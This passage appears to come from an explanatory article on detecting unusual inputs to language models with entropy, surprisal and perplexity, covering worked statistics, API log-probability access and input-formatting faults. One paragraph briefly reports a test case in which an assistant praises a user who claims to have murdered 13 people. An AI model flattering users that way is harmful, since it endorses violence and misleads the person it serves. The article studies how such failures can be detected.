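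Similarly, in the summarisation test, CNN articles were the hardest to tell from BBC ones, while Reddit posts and chat dialogues were much easier. But text that looks very different to a reader may still be easy for the model to predict if its wording is formulaic, even when the source is unfamiliar. In the translation test, perplexity detected legal texts worse than guessing, and entropy was barely better than guessing. Annual reports were just as hard to detect with Pythia.

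The number of affected tokens matters too, because a long ordinary passage can dilute a short anomaly. Feng and colleagues looked at perplexity token by token to find out why it helped with some failures and not others. In one sycophantic conversation, the user claims to have murdered 13 people and the assistant praises their "boldness and decisiveness". Extravagant compliments fill the answer, and many of its tokens have high perplexity. In a conversation about a missing tool, the user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a function that calculates mortgage payments. Only a few tokens there have high perplexity, so they have little effect on the average.

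The pizza example also changes the content but not the style. The function call has the correct format and uses a function on the list the assistant received. It is wrong only because it doesn't match the user's request. Perplexity is much better at detecting changes of style, such as the abbreviations and hashtags in Twitter posts. Arora and colleagues found the same contrast in tests on reviews and news articles.

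Perplexity can also miss text written entirely in an unusual style if that style is predictable. Programming answers differ greatly from the everyday conversations in the MOOD training set, but adding perplexity caught only 0.1% of the insecure code. Code follows strict syntax and repeats the same names, so a pretrained model can assign high probabilities to much of it. The security flaw may occupy only a line or two, and similar unsafe code is common enough online that even those lines may not get low probabilities.

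## Running the check and reading the result

Suppose a company uses an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, to answer customers' emails. It tested the model on last year's emails and wants to know whether any of this month's are unlike them. The steps are:

1. Decide what "unusual" means. The company is looking for emails that differ from last year's in topic or source, so an email can count as unusual even if the model read millions like it in training.
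2. Collect a baseline set of ordinary inputs of the same kind, length and format. Here these are last year's emails, inside the same instructions and chat template.
3. Run the model once over each complete input, at temperature 1 and without top-p filtering. Record the entropy and the surprisal at every position in the email.
4. Rank each email's scores against those of the baseline set, and treat both very high and very low ranks as unusual.
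5. Read the text at the positions with the most extreme scores.
6. Repair any fault in the input and run the model again.

The baseline has to be fairly large. With 100 baseline emails, a cut-off with a false positive rate of 1% depends on a single email. With 1,000 emails, the standard error of the rate is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000), or about 0.3 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 0.4% and 1.6%.

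Step 3 needs only one run because a transformer predicts the next token at every position in its input. The prediction after token t − 1 gives both the entropy and the surprisal for token t.

Scoring code can easily pair a token with the wrong prediction. To test for this, the company can sample a few thousand tokens from the model at temperature 1 and score them with the same code. Mean surprisal should be close to mean entropy. If the code pairs each token with the prediction for the next token, mean surprisal will be far too high.

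The company should also choose its scores before it looks at the new emails. If it checks mean entropy, mean surprisal and the highest 20-token window for both unusually high and unusually low values, it runs six tests. If each test wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails and the tests are independent, together they wrongly flag 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9%, of ordinary emails.

The ranks identify which emails to read, but finding out why they stand out requires reading the text. It helps to print the model's top choice beside each surprising token. A surprising surname or order number is usually harmless, and at the start of a sentence it is normal for the model to spread its probability across many tokens. A cluster of surprising tokens in the middle of an ordinary sentence deserves more attention. In step 6, the company should change one thing at a time so it knows which repair brought the score back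 to normal.

### Cost and access

The check takes little compute for anyone who can run the model. A common rule of thumb is that a model uses about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations for 1,000 emails of 1,000 tokens each, which a single data-centre GPU can do in a few minutes. The weights occupy 16 GB at two bytes per parameter. The complete predictions for one 1,000-token email occupy another 0.4 GB, with a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens and four bytes per probability, so it is better to store only the entropy and surprisal.

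Commercial services give much less access. One of OpenAI's programming interfaces, documented in *Create chat completion*, returns log probabilities only for output tokens, with up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists the log probability settings as unsupported whenever the model reasons before it answers. Developers can turn reasoning off in some models but not in GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide.

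Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains how to print the chosen token and its alternatives at each output position. Documentation from LangChain, a software library, gives a range of 1 to 20 alternatives. But in August 2026 the user J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities. Someone replied that this was intended for all Gemini 3 models.

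| Model | Log probabilities in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Output tokens, with reasoning turned off |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Output tokens |

Even a supported setting may not work. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers report that GPT-5.2 returned a server error when they asked for two or more alternatives, while GPT-5.1 returned five. GPT-5.4 failed in one test and later returned 20, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Access can also depend on the interface. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API*, a post on Google's forum, reports that a newer Google interface lacked the logprobs settings an older one had.

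With only the top 20 tokens, a user can still put limits on the entropy. Let r be the probability that the 20 tokens leave over, and V the size of the vocabulary. The entropy is lowest if one token has all of r and highest if the other V − 20 tokens share it equally, so

H_low = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − r ln r

H_high = H_low + r ln(V − 20)

where the sum runs over the 20 tokens. With V = 100,278 and r = 0.01, the two limits are only 0.12 nats apart. For distribution B, which gave half its probability to one token and divided the rest among 1,000 others, r is 0.49 and the limits are 0.77 and 6.4 nats. The calculation is therefore useful when r is small and nearly useless when it is large.

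None of these services returns probabilities for the tokens in the prompt. Only the prediction for the first output token depends on the prompt alone, and in a post-trained model that prediction may be sharply peaked whatever the prompt contains. To measure a prompt's surprisal, a user has to run an open-weight model. The result shows how unusual the prompt is for that model, which may differ from the commercial one in its training data and tokenizer.

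### Methods that need more access

*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) groups detectors by what they require. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box methods also need its weights and knowledge of its architecture. Open-box methods need still more, such as the training data, examples of unusual input or control over the training.

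Entropy is a black-box score in this scheme because it depends only on the output probabilities. But commercial services withhold most of those probabilities, so a user who wants entropy and surprisal throughout a prompt usually needs the model's weights.

The researchers also propose a white-box method, BLOOD, which measures how strongly a layer's output reacts to tiny changes in its input. If J is the matrix of these reactions (the derivative of each output with respect to each input), the score is the sum of its squared entries. Calculating the whole matrix would be slow, so they estimate the sum from random vectors v and w:

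score ≈ average of (wᵀ J v)²

The researchers use 50 pairs of vectors for each layer. They expect low scores on familiar text, because training should make the steps between layers smoother for text like the training data.

They tested the method on two small transformers, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which they had trained as classifiers on eight datasets. The unusual input came from a large and varied collection of news sentences. In a further test, the classifiers had learned from SST-2 film reviews and received Yelp reviews of businesses. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over the eight datasets in the news columns:

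| Score | Access | RoBERTa, news | ELECTRA, news | RoBERTa, Yelp | ELECTRA, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | Black-box | 78.5% | 80.3% | 54.3% | 43.0% |
| Entropy | Black-box | 79.3% | 81.2% | 54.3% | 43.0% |
| Entropy with dropout | White-box | 80.0% | 81.5% | 48.2% | 38.0% |
| BLOOD, last layer | White-box | 80.6% | 87.0% | 62.7% | 59.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Open-box | 92.5% | 90.0% | 59.4% | 39.3% |

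Training data made the largest difference on the news sentences, where Mahalanobis distance was best for both models. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, required 30 runs per input and improved on ordinary entropy by less than a point.

None of the methods that Jelenić and colleagues tested did well on Yelp reviews. They suspect that the classifiers were more confident on these reviews because the reviews are longer and contain more clues to the writer's opinion. However, perplexity separated the same two kinds of review almost perfectly in the test by Arora and colleagues.

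The LessWrong post *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution given only model weights* describes another white-box method, which changes an image slightly and measures how far the activations in the middle of an image model turn from their original direction. The author argues that a model uses more of its internal space for the kinds of images it trained on, so a small change should turn the activations further for a familiar image than for an unfamiliar one.

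A commenter pointed to six papers on the subject. The author objected that they either required a dataset or only found that classifiers are less confident on unusual input. The author also rejected gradient-based methods because they need labels and the model's loss function. Another reader doubted the new method because the post showed results for only four images, some of them photographs with scribbles on top. The reader also asked why activations shouldn't change quickly in some familiar regions and slowly in others. The author replied with the argument about internal space, but that argument doesn't rule out this possibility.

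The post and BLOOD also make opposite predictions about familiar input. A small change should have a larger effect on it according to the post, and a smaller one according to Jelenić and colleagues. Both could be right, since they measure different things in different networks. A user with a new model could therefore calculate a score from the weights alone, but would need a baseline set of ordinary examples to learn whether a high or low score indicates unusual input.

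### Finding faults in the input

The check works well for finding mistakes in how a program prepares its input, because a user can fix the mistake and see whether the scores change. For example, the prompt "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one continuation, "Sweden".

If a program saves the prompt as UTF-8 and reads it back as Latin-1, "Vänern" becomes "VÃ¤nern", because UTF-8 stores "ä" as two bytes and Latin-1 treats each byte as a separate character. Surprisal should rise at the damaged characters, and the probabilities for the next token may be spread more evenly across tokens if the model no longer recognises the name. In a long document, the same damage would recur at every accented letter.

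A trailing space is harder to see. In GPT-2's vocabulary and many later ones, a common word and the space before it form a single token. If the prompt ends with a space, that space becomes a separate token, and adding the usual token for " Sweden" would produce two spaces in a row. The model has to continue from a point that is rare in ordinary text. This affects only the last position, so an average over the prompt could easily miss it, but that position matters most because the answer starts there.

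Many models are also trained with a special marker at the start of every text. A program may leave it out, or include it twice if both the tokenizer and the chat template add it. The first token often serves as an attention sink, so a mistake there can disturb predictions throughout the text.

A chat template from the wrong model family is likely to cause high surprisal mainly at the template's markers, because the tokenizer doesn't recognise them and splits them into ordinary letters and punctuation. It may also affect the first tokens of the answer. The model may still give a sensible reply, so the mistake is easy to overlook.

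Comparing new inputs with a baseline set can miss faults like these. If the same program prepares both, it leaves the start marker out of both, and the ranks look normal. The absolute perplexity can help reveal the fault. Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of about 13 on the ordinary texts that Carlsson and colleagues used, so a perplexity of several hundred on similar text would suggest a fault in the program. A user can also run the same prompts with and without the suspected fault and compare the two results for each prompt.

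### Ruling out an explanation in an experiment

Researchers can use the same measurements to test whether improbable text explains a surprising result. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked post-trained models 40 questions, such as how vaccines work, and added small restrictions such as "Do not use any commas in your response." Across seven models and eight restrictions, GPT-4o rated the restricted answers 17–48% lower for comprehensiveness, and human raters found similar losses in the three models they judged. Banning commas cut the average answer from Llama 3.1 8B from 685 tokens to 297.

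One possible explanation is that long answers without commas are so rare that the models can hardly produce them. To test this, the researchers let three models answer 10 questions freely and then rewrite the answers without commas or without the word "the". The rewritten answers from Llama and Mistral kept 96% and 91% of the original length, and those from Qwen kept 59%. The researchers then used the base version of each model to measure the perplexity of every answer, given the question:

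| Model | Free answer | Short restricted answer | Rewritten answer | Ratio of rewritten to free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.51 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 2.54 |

For Llama, the thorough restricted answers were almost as predictable as the free ones, which is good evidence against the explanation. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues draw the same conclusion for Mistral, but on weaker evidence. Mistral's ratio of 1.51 means that average surprisal rose by 0.41 nats per token, from only 0.64 nats in the free answers. The test also lacks a baseline for the ratio. Rewriting an answer without any restriction might raise its perplexity too, so it isn't clear how much of the increase comes from the missing words or commas.

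The researchers could not rule out improbable text as an explanation for Qwen's answers without commas, where the ratio was 3.28. They conclude that it plays a secondary part there. Qwen's ratio was 1.80 for answers without "the".

They also argue that higher probability doesn't explain why the models choose short answers, since the short answers did not have lower perplexity than the rewritten ones. That finding holds for Llama and Qwen but not for Mistral, whose short answers had a perplexity of 2.2, against 2.8 for the rewritten ones.

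Perplexity also leaves out the effect of length. In one example without "the", Qwen's short answer about vaccines had 55 words and its rewritten answer had 323. If we count one token per word and use Qwen's average perplexities, the total surprisal is about 95 nats for the short answer and 526 for the rewritten one, so the short answer is far more probable as a whole.

The test measured whether the answers were improbable for a base model, so it can't show whether the request was unlike the examples in post-training. The paper's other results are compatible with that possibility. Under the same restrictions, comprehensiveness fell by only 8% in Llama's base model and 11% in Mistral's, and it rose by 7% in Qwen's. So post-training must cause much of the problem, perhaps because its examples rarely include such restrictions. Testing this would take a baseline of requests with more common instructions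 of similar length. The comparison would focus on the first few tokens of the answer, because the predictions with and without a restriction already differed clearly there.

### Single inputs and sets of inputs

Even a detector with a low false positive rate can be wrong most of the time when unusual inputs are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that the company receives 10,000 emails, of which 50 are unusual, and that the check catches 45% of the unusual ones at a false positive rate of 1%. (Feng and colleagues' guard model had a mean recall of 43% at that rate with perplexity added.) The check correctly flags 22.5 emails on average and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,950, or 99.5. Only 18% of the flags are right. The share depends heavily on how common unusual emails are:

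| Unusual emails among 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 4% |
| 50 | 22.5 | 99.5 | 18% |
| 500 | 225 | 95 | 70% |

The check can still save work. If 50 of the emails are unusual, an employee who reads the 122 flagged ones finds about one unusual email in every five or six, compared with one in 200 when reading at random. But the check misses more than half of the unusual emails, so a missing flag is weak evidence that an email is ordinary. Automatically rejecting every flagged email would mostly affect customers who sent ordinary emails.

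Comparing whole sets of inputs is more reliable. Suppose, again hypothetically, that mean entropy is 0.2 nats higher in this month's emails than in last year's. Within each set, the emails' values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. For telling a new email from an old one, mean entropy then has an

AUROC = Φ(0.2 / (0.5 × √2)) = Φ(0.28) ≈ 61%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The score is therefore only slightly better than guessing for a single email. With 100 emails from each set, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

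0.5 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.071 nats

The difference of 0.2 nats is then 2.8 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance if the two sets had the same average.

Comparing each input with an altered version of itself is even more sensitive. Suppose the company runs the same 100 emails through two chat templates, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.9. The standard deviation of the differences is 0.5 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)), or 0.22 nats, and the standard error of their average is 0.022. A difference of 0.2 nats is then about nine standard errors, so the check works well for finding faults that affect every input.

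A clear difference between two sets still needs an explanation. Predictions usually become more peaked as the context gets longer, so this month's emails might have higher entropy just because they are shorter. The average also doesn't show how many emails changed. A rise of 0.2 nats could mean that every email is slightly less predictable, or that 10% rose by 2 nats and the rest didn't change. Sorting the emails by score would distinguish the two cases and, in the second, show which emails to read.
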